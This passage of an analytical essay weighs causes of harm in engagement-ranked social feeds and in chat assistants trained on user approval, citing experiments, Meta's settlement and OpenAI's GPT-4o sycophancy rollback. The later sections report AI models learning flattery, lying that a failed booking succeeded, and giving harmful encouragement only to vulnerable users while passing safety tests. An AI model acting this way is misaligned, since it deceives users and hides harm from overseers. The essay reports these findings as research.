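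The 2026 settlement is another example of a large firm changing its surroundings, since a small one could not have persuaded dozens of attorneys general to pursue its competitors. Meta could also have asked Congress for common rules on notifications or time limits years before the trial. A company caught in a trap can keep its own feed competitive for now while campaigning openly for a rule that would bind everyone, including itself, an option the test does not cover.

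### What Meta gains if its rivals must follow

*Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice* (Swift and Dinzeo, 2026) notes that the deal could benefit Meta by drawing rivals into the same rules while leaving its core recommendation business largely intact. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists "regulatory capture via litigation", a company's use of a lawsuit to turn government power to its own advantage, among the criticisms of the settlement.

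A motive of this kind doesn't refute the structural explanation. In the payoff table, both companies would benefit from a rule that raised their payoffs from 8 to 10, but each would gain most from a rule that restrained only the other. Meta's support for common limits is therefore consistent with wanting to escape a trap and with wanting to burden its competitors. The details of the rules it supports are better evidence of its motive, because a company that only wanted to escape wouldn't need terms that favour it.

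The evidence on this point is mixed. Excluding videos of 22 minutes or more helps YouTube, which has far more of them than Instagram, and excluding messaging helps Snap as well as Meta. The limits that would follow Industry-Wide Adoption look more favourable to Meta. They allow an hour per app and two hours across a company's apps, so a teenager could spend an hour on Instagram and another on Facebook, but only one on TikTok. How much this helps Meta depends on whether teenagers still want to use Facebook. The matching payment is also a heavier burden for a company that earns less than Meta.

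The parties also chose to limit hours but left engagement ranking in place. If every competitor signed, a teenager would have less time for each app, but each company would still profit from making its app as hard as possible to stop using during that time.

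## What happens when the ranking, the owner or the market changes

The three explanations predict that different changes would help. If specification failure is the cause, a better objective should reduce the harm even if the same company runs the feed. If corporate misuse is the cause, the harm should shrink under an owner with different motives. If the cause is structural, a company that improves its feed alone, whether through a new objective or a new owner, will lose users to its rivals, so only a change that binds all the competing companies will last.

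In practice the predictions overlap. If researchers find a formula that makes a feed less hostile, a better objective is available, but the company may already know about it and not want it. A small loss of engagement under the better formula suggests that the old formula was a mistake, while a large loss suggests that the owner's motives or the competition are keeping the old formula in place.

### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

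In 2020 Meta and a group of outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users around the US presidential election. About 194,000 Facebook users accepted an invitation to take part, shown at the top of the feed (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). Three of the experiments changed what people saw. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Another experiment removed every reshared post. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed some of their 23,377 participants fewer posts from politically like-minded people and pages (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

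| Change to the feed | What people then saw on Facebook | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | Over two-thirds more from untrustworthy sources, almost half as much incivility | None detected |
| No reshared posts | Less political news, less from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | About a third less from such sources, less incivility and misinformation | None detected |

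People with the chronological feed spent far less time on both platforms, whereas removing reshares cut time on Facebook by only about 5%. Participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and those without reshares spent 64% more. In April 2020 Zuckerberg had been unwilling to limit reshares across the board if this materially reduced MSI. The experiment went further and removed them altogether, but the 5% is a drop in time spent, not in MSI.

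Three months without the ranking did not reduce polarization, but the ranking may still drive it. The chronological feed removed one objective without supplying a better one. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that it is not a reasonable alternative, since people liked the posts less and saw more from untrustworthy sources. The participants' friends also still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they passed on. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment cannot capture how ranking changes what people write. For instance, Polish and Spanish parties would have faced the same pressure to attack their opponents whichever feed a few thousand volunteers received.

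Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### Moving hostile posts down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that tested a specific improvement by re-ranking people's feeds on X without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed before it appeared on the screen, and a language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about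 a tenth of the average participant's feed.

After three days with the normal feed, 1,256 people spent a week in one of two experiments. One moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of its participants, and the other added more hostile posts. Participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Each change is roughly what the United States has experienced over three years of growing animosity. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

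The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but the version that *Science* published in 2025 found a drop in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts in total, but reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also describes the drop as slight.

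This is fairly good evidence that a better objective can reduce one kind of harm without a change in the feed's owner. But the treatment lasted only a week, all the participants were Democrats or Republicans who already saw a lot of political content, and the researchers took their last measurement the day after it ended.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, six-month experiment, described in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They used a browser extension to apply these five algorithms to Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Each of the 9,386 participants received one of the five rankings or kept the platforms' own.

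| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals sound conservative or the reverse | Not significant |
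| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted articles from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. These benefits are very small for half a year of changed feeds. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people scroll mainly on their phones.

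The effects on time were also small, and they differed by platform. Participants spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may still be able to benefit society without losing business.

On X, the experiment found something close to a pure specification failure. The owner could have had a less polarizing feed that people used slightly more. He may not have known this, since no company can try every formula. Facebook is a harder case because even a loss of 22 seconds can matter to a company. Kuaishou's engineers counted a gain of about 25 seconds a day as a success. A manager whose team must raise time spent would consider the kind of improvement Stray and colleagues tested to be a failed launch.

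Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under the new rankings, judging by questions such as whether they had recently learned something useful or seen something that affected them badly. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes were mainly responsible. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts they might have valued. An objective aimed at reducing polarization leaves out some things users value too, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. But the combination of moving bridging posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization with no significant decline in reported experience.

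Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension completed the last survey, but the researchers found no sign that the dropout rate differed between the groups.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would then have a reason to write more constructive posts. That is plausible, but Facebook hoped for something similar in 2018 when it began to reward conversation, and publishers learned that they could start conversations with insults. A formula that rewards signs of compassion might lead creators to write more compassionate posts, or only to add the words that the formula rewards.

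### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All these experiments changed the feeds of people who were used to a ranked one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) also tested switching the ranking on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the engagement-ranked feed or the chronological one, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

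The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (may be chance) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | No significant effect |

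The asymmetry probably arises because people keep following the accounts that the algorithm introduces to them. X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations, and it favoured conservative posts. Those who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds of both groups and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had used the algorithm for the seven weeks.

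The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram may have missed an effect of the ranked feed that lasts after users leave it. Suppose a man tries the ranked feed in July, follows six activists he finds there and goes back to the chronological feed in September. He still sees the activists every day. An experiment that began in September would show no change from switching off the algorithm, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never influenced him.

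This is better evidence than the YouTube and TikTok audits that a deployed feed can change people, because the participants were real people whose behaviour changed along with their answers. It doesn't show that making people more conservative helped X's software meet its objective. The algorithm also didn't affect how participants felt about the two parties. The group that switched it on was fairly small, at about 1,200 people including its comparison group, and had earlier chosen to avoid the ranked feed, so its members may react to it differently from everyone else.

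Even if the specification explanation is right, the result means that a company that corrects its objective today may see little improvement for some time, because its users will still be following the accounts that the old objective recommended.

### Another owner, another source of income

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, which would be a natural test of whether the owner matters if the records were better. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. Musk therefore did not create the tilt. He may have increased it, but the two studies used different methods, so comparing them cannot show whether he did.

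Musk kept both the advertising and the ranking by engagement, so a company whose income does not depend on advertising provides a better test of motive. A subscription service earns as much from a customer who watches for one hour as from one who watches for five, provided that both renew. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this changes which feed is the most profitable. In the earlier example, a session was worth 9 to the user on the original feed and 1 on the more moreish one. If a subscription costs the equivalent of 5 per session, a user who foresees these values will pay for the original and cancel the moreish version. An advertising company would prefer the moreish version because its sessions are longer.

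Subscription services still need a proxy for how much customers value them. People decide whether to renew only once a month or once a year, too rarely to guide daily recommendations, and hours watched are the obvious substitute. Netflix starts the next episode automatically unless the viewer turns this off, even on plans without advertisements, where another episode brings in no extra money. Presumably it expects people who watch more to cancel less. That may well be true on average, but this expectation gives the service a reason to keep someone watching until two in the morning. Even renewal is an imperfect measure of value, because some customers forget to cancel a service they no longer enjoy.

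Public broadcasters are further from the advertising model. The BBC gets most of its income from a licence fee and has a duty to inform and educate as well as entertain. But it has to convince the public and Parliament that the fee is worth paying, and large audiences are the easiest evidence to offer. Its streaming service, iPlayer, also plays the next episode by default. A recommender that maximized viewing there would overlook the same things as it would anywhere else.

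Few people accuse iPlayer of ruining politics, but this is weak evidence about the effect of its owner's motives. Editors commission or buy everything in its catalogue, so users cannot post insults for the software to spread. The same is true of Netflix. To isolate the effect of the owner's motive, researchers would need to compare feeds with similar content but different sources of income, and nobody appears to have done so in an experiment.

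The Danish newspaper whose data Kruse and colleagues used shows what an owner with editorial goals can do, and how hard it is to avoid proxies. The underlying recommender still learned from clicks. The researchers estimated the mix of subjects the editors wanted from the articles on lists the editors had already put together. This estimate covered only the subject of each article, so a careful investigation of a murder and a lurid one both counted as "crime". The researchers' method narrowed the gap between each reader's top ten articles and the editors' mix by at most 10%, while an older method narrowed it by up to 87%.

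A different motive therefore seems to help mainly by making an owner willing to correct the proxy. It does not supply the correction.

### More competitors, same feed

Cooper and Arnao attribute bad feeds to too little competition, whereas the structural explanation attributes them to the pressure that competition creates. TikTok's arrival helps in comparing the two explanations because it gave the established platforms a strong new rival. Cooper and Arnao observe that YouTube and Instagram copied its feed of videos from strangers. But TikTok also sells advertising, and such a feed is a more effective way to maximize predicted engagement. The number of competitors may therefore matter less than how they make money. Cooper and Arnao partly accept this, noting that the existing rivals all have the same incentives. They want rules that would make it easier for people to leave a platform, such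 as requiring platforms to exchange posts with one another.

Bridging algorithms have also had little chance to compete in the market. According to Cooper and Arnao, platforms use them only to choose the notes that add context to users' posts, not in the main feed.

The 2020 experiments provide some evidence on what happens when one company changes its feed and its competitors don't. Over the study period, people who received a chronological feed spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2.2 hours) and 20% more on YouTube (about 5.6 hours). People who lost only their reshared posts showed no significant move to other platforms. This suggests that a company loses users' time to competitors if it makes its feed much less absorbing, but has room for changes that reduce use by a few per cent.

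A competitor could still exploit small losses if they added up over several years. Meta's settlement makes its strictest limits depend on TikTok, YouTube and Snap, which suggests that the company takes this risk seriously, or at least finds it useful to say so.

### A simulated network

Some of these problems might arise whoever ran the feed and however it ranked posts. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* with 500 simulated users, each controlled by a language model. Each user had a profile, including age, income, religion and party, based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

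The simulation had no company, advertisers or predictions of engagement, but it developed three familiar problems:

- About 92% of follows were between users on the same political side.
- The most popular 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.
- More partisan users tended to have slightly more followers and reposts.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that reposting explains much of this. People repost what provokes them, and their followers see it. Some of those followers begin to follow the original author, whose later posts then reach more people. If so, better ranking can only partly fix the problem.

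The simulated platform did have a simple form of ranking, however. Each user saw ten posts at a time, and five of them were popular posts from strangers. The fairest test of a network without an algorithm is therefore the version in which Larooij and Törnberg replaced those five with the newest posts. Attention became much more equal, and the most popular user had 56 followers instead of about 203, so the inequality depended heavily on ranking by popularity. The other two problems remained. Users still followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger.

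They also tried five other changes. Two of these, showing users more posts from the other side and hiding people's profiles, had almost no effect. Favouring posts that showed empathy and reasoning did the most to weaken the link between partisanship and popularity, and it cut the share of follows within the same side from about 92% to 87%. But it also concentrated attention on a narrow set of posts.

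These results are a reason to doubt that ranking explains everything, but they don't show much more. The link between partisanship and popularity was weak, accounting for about 1% of the differences in follower numbers, and it almost vanished in one of the five runs. Language models may also behave more like political stereotypes than people do. A real Republican might follow a Democrat because they both keep bees, while a model instructed to act as a Republican may give more weight to party. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other language models, which rules out a quirk of one product but not a bias that all of them share. They acknowledge that such simulations are hard to check against reality, and theirs did not measure whether users enjoyed the platform.

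Researchers still have a practical reason to use simulations. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains that browser extensions are expensive to build and platforms increasingly restrict outside access. The paper uses simulated users to compare several changes before anyone tests them on people, which is a sensible way to rule out weak ideas cheaply.

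If Larooij and Törnberg are right about reposting, part of the harm fits none of the three explanations well. It would be structural in that the network's design produces it, but competition between companies would not cause it, and it would remain even if all the platforms agreed to rank differently.

### Four hard cases

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction without a new owner or an agreement with its rivals. The delay of more than two years suggests the company tolerated the error for part of that time.

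Staff could easily add a penalty to the formula for midnight notifications that wake teenagers. But Meta already understood how notifications brought teenagers back, so the missing penalty was not the main obstacle. A company that cared more about sleep than about late sessions would have silenced the app at night. Teenagers would sleep better still if every app went quiet at the same hour.

The repeated sad content that the European Commission described on TikTok is a less clear case. A boy whose girlfriend has left him watches several sad videos to the end, and the system correctly predicts that he will watch another. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. One remedy is to lower the ranking score of each further video on the same theme, as X already does for further posts by the same author. A subscription service that ranked by watch time would need the same remedy.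 However, TikTok has now heard the Commission's objections, and if it confirms the problem internally and leaves the feed unchanged, it can no longer claim that it didn't know.

In the last case, which is hypothetical, a charity runs a free, ad-free video app for teenagers and ranks videos by watch time because its staff believe that more viewing means more learning. The app will recommend an eight-part series on fixing a tap over a single clear tutorial. Replacing the staff with equally well-meaning people would not help unless they changed the measure. Competition would matter only if the charity's funders gave their grants to whichever app reported the most hours watched.

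| Case | Would a better objective help under the same owner? | Would an owner with other motives help? | Does everyone need to change together? | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the angry reaction | Yes, and Facebook adopted one | Perhaps, by acting sooner | No | Specification failure, which the company then tolerated |
| Midnight notifications to teenagers | Only if the company wants to use it | Yes | No, but it would help more | Corporate misuse |
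| Repeated sad content | Yes, if it limits repetition | Only if the new owner also changes the objective | Only if variety costs a lot of viewing | Specification failure, or misuse if the company confirms the harm and carries on |
| Non-profit feed that maximizes watch time | Yes | No, since profit is not the motive | Only if funders reward hours watched | Specification failure |

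## Assistants and agents trained on user approval

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI writes its own answers instead of ranking posts, but the company behind it still has to decide which answers are better. Users provide plenty of easily collected evidence when they tap a thumbs-up, choose between two answers, come back the next day or buy a subscription. A company that uses these signals to train its assistant, or to decide which version to release, relies on a proxy for quality, much as a feed does.

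One likely result of training on user approval is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to please or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. A feed can show a man posts that take his side only if someone has written them, whereas an assistant can write a new argument for his side of a quarrel with his brother, using details he has just typed in.

### How approval enters the training

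OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains new versions of ChatGPT. Engineers start with a model that can already predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a request, several reward signals rate the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's staff choose the weight of each signal, as a recommender platform's staff do for each user action in a ranking score.

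Suppose a woman asks whether she should leave her job to sell candles. The table gives invented scores for two answers, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Total if approval has weight 0.1 | Total if approval has weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank about the risks | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

Training favours the frank answer at the lower approval weight but the flattering one at the higher weight, where helpfulness still counts for more than twice as much as approval.

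Meta tried weights like these on real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people leave on about one in a thousand messages from Meta AI. They chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

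In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The assistant's tone became more positive and "bubbly". Both versions scored worse than the original on helpfulness and safety, and the drop in helpfulness grew with the weight. When trained too heavily to earn hearts, the model ended its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, since users seldom react warmly to them.

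If one message in a thousand gets a heart, a 28% increase means about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. Training on such a rare reaction can change the tone of everyone's conversations. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and do not claim to optimize true satisfaction. Their test did not measure whether users were better off.

### Training on simulated users

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had explored how badly such training could go in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Carroll also led the work on preference shift in recommenders. The team started with small, safety-trained models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those the simulated users had rated especially well or badly.

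| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing that the booking had worked | Claim success after the booking tool had failed |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
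| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while everyone else got sensible answers. A company that looked at average results could easily miss this. The trained models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

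Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning bad weather in New York.

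No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the rule in the setting about risky choices is unrealistic. The result for the 2% still deserves attention because it requires only a few users who reward bad advice. It also didn't depend on long-term planning, since the training horizon was only one or two exchanges.

### Training to win customers and votes

Sellers and politicians can also tune a model on their audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions of the text, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. Training then reinforced the version that most readers preferred. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

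The table shows results for the method that also taught the models to predict the readers' comments. The win rate is how often simulated readers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which texts were misleading.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
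| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

A trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another example, a post about a bombing reported 80 deaths, while the news article reported at least 78.

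El and Zou's summary sounds more alarming than these figures. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, and leaves out Llama's fall. It also lists Llama's gain in votes alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. But across the two models and five kinds of harmful content, harm increased in nine cases out of ten. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated readers.

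The paper presents its results as a race to the bottom between competitors, but during training each model's texts competed only with other texts by the same model. A monopolist that tuned its sales pitches on customers' choices would have the same problem, so the experiment supports specification failure at least as well as structural risk.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 widely used models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of the answers that took a clear position. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as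 forging a supervisor's signature. The 51% figure depends on the choice of posts, because any adviser gentler than the forum would score above zero, but the pattern held when the researchers used other people's judgments as the standard.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight exchanges. Some used a version that affirmed their actions, and the rest used one that disapproved. Those who were affirmed felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the answers as better, trusted the AI more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence.

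These experiments had no neutral version for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving AI making people unusually apologetic.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral version and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either talked every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They felt nearly as well understood by the AI as by the people around them, and became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask those people.

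The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group and was no less intellectually humble. In an additional study of 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic AI than after a neutral one. This supports the suspicion that disapproval explains part of Cheng and colleagues' results, although the two studies measured different things. Three weeks of conversations may be too short to show the effects of confiding in an assistant for years.

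Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Those who preferred the challenging AI were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Sycophancy is harder to correct than a feed of angry posts because people who have just received a flattering answer tend to say that they liked it. Twitter users, by contrast, told Milli and colleagues that they did not want the political tweets that engagement ranking selected, so asking them would have improved the feed. It might be better to ask people who sought advice about a quarrel whether they had made up a month later. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue for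 judging assistants over longer periods. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI made the doctors more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

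The update had combined several changes that looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is the problem in the candle example, where a second signal becomes strong enough to change which answer scores highest.

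Before release, the update did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to support their impression, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

User approval had therefore served as both a reward in training and evidence that the training had worked. A company that does this has no independent check on whether the training worked. Facebook made a similar mistake if it judged its 2018 formula by the comments and reshares that the formula rewarded.

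### What OpenAI wanted and what it knew

Specification failure explains the April update well. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and said it wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions. Its published rules for the model's behaviour already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which suggests that the rules were not just for show. Facebook, by contrast, took about a year to limit its reshare term for even a few topics. By the test used for Facebook, OpenAI wanted the correction for its own reasons and accepted what it had to give up to make it.

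The speed of OpenAI's rollback is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the company still had the previous version and the flattery was obvious to anyone who used the new one. The rollback also removed only what the update had added. Cheng and colleagues later found GPT-4o, among other models, to be sycophantic.

The case for misuse depends on what OpenAI knew before the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, it also found that the team responsible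 for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but lost the argument when tests showed that users kept coming back.

This charge is more serious than OpenAI's own account, in which a few testers felt vaguely uneasy and users liked the new version. In both accounts, the company put its measurements of users ahead of its staff's judgment, but the accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Releasing the update was reckless if the team had warned of harm to users, but is more fairly called negligent if the team had said only that the tone was wrong. Neither account shows that OpenAI knew of a serious harm and accepted it, and the company stopped once the problem was plain.

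OpenAI has less excuse for anything similar after May 2025, because its own analysis explained how user ratings can favour agreement. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a release, but it kept using user signals. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on people's choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT displayed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users loved the model. Altman referred to similar signals again in a later memo to staff. Training on them is not misuse in itself, but it would become misuse if a model failed the new tests and OpenAI released it anyway because users kept coming back to it.

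### What competition rewarded

Competition explains what happened after the update better than it explains the update itself. Users did not connect emotionally with GPT-5, a later model, as much as OpenAI wanted. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The company aimed to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red".

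Users also put pressure on OpenAI. Fans of GPT-4o had already persuaded the company to keep it once, and many protested again when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. Some complained that its successor was cold. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, or perhaps 100,000 people. OpenAI could lose them without much harm because they were a tiny part of ChatGPT's audience. It would be much harder for the company to make every model blunt if users could easily switch to a more agreeable rival.

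Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem and that fixing it fully would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. Cheng and colleagues' results for 11 models support the first claim. But similar behaviour across models does not prove that competition caused the sycophancy, since most developers train their models in similar ways. A company could help test this by making its assistant noticeably less agreeable and publishing how many users left. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggests that some would leave, though choosing whom to keep talking to for a few minutes is much easier than changing assistants.

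### Advertisers, subscribers and companions

How much a company gains from flattering users depends partly on who pays for the assistant. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI postponed its advertising plans during its December 2025 "code red" to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI began testing ads with some American users in February 2026, after promising that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on its apps, except in some countries. These conversations can be more valuable to advertisers than clicks because they can reveal specific plans, such as a couple's intention to move house.

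OpenAI says that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, said in February 2026 that it would not put ads in conversations, partly because ads would give the company a reason to prolong them. Han and colleagues at Meta write that the true objective is to deliver "utility, delight, and trust", and they used predicted heart reactions to pursue delight. These statements are hard to verify. X has published the weights in its ranking score, but outsiders have no comparable figures for the current versions of ChatGPT or Claude. An assistant that is not optimized for time spent can still be sycophantic, because a flattering answer can be short.

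Subscriptions give an AI company little reason to prolong conversations, whereas a feed has an incentive to keep people scrolling. The company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so a customer who pays a flat fee and chats for hours is less profitable than one who gets help and leaves. But the company also needs customers to renew, and Cheng and colleagues found that people are more inclined to return to an AI that takes their side. This gives the company some reason to make its answers flattering.

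Companion apps, which offer an artificial friend or partner, are the assistants most like a feed. In 2023 the developers of the companion app Chai described rewarding its chatbots directly for keeping people talking. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30%. Long conversations are part of what a companion app offers, so their length is weak evidence of whether something has gone wrong. Denton and colleagues cite evidence that companions can relieve loneliness, but also that people can become dependent on them and find human relationships harder. The same person could experience both, feeling less lonely day to day while losing friends over a year.

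### Agents with access to email and money

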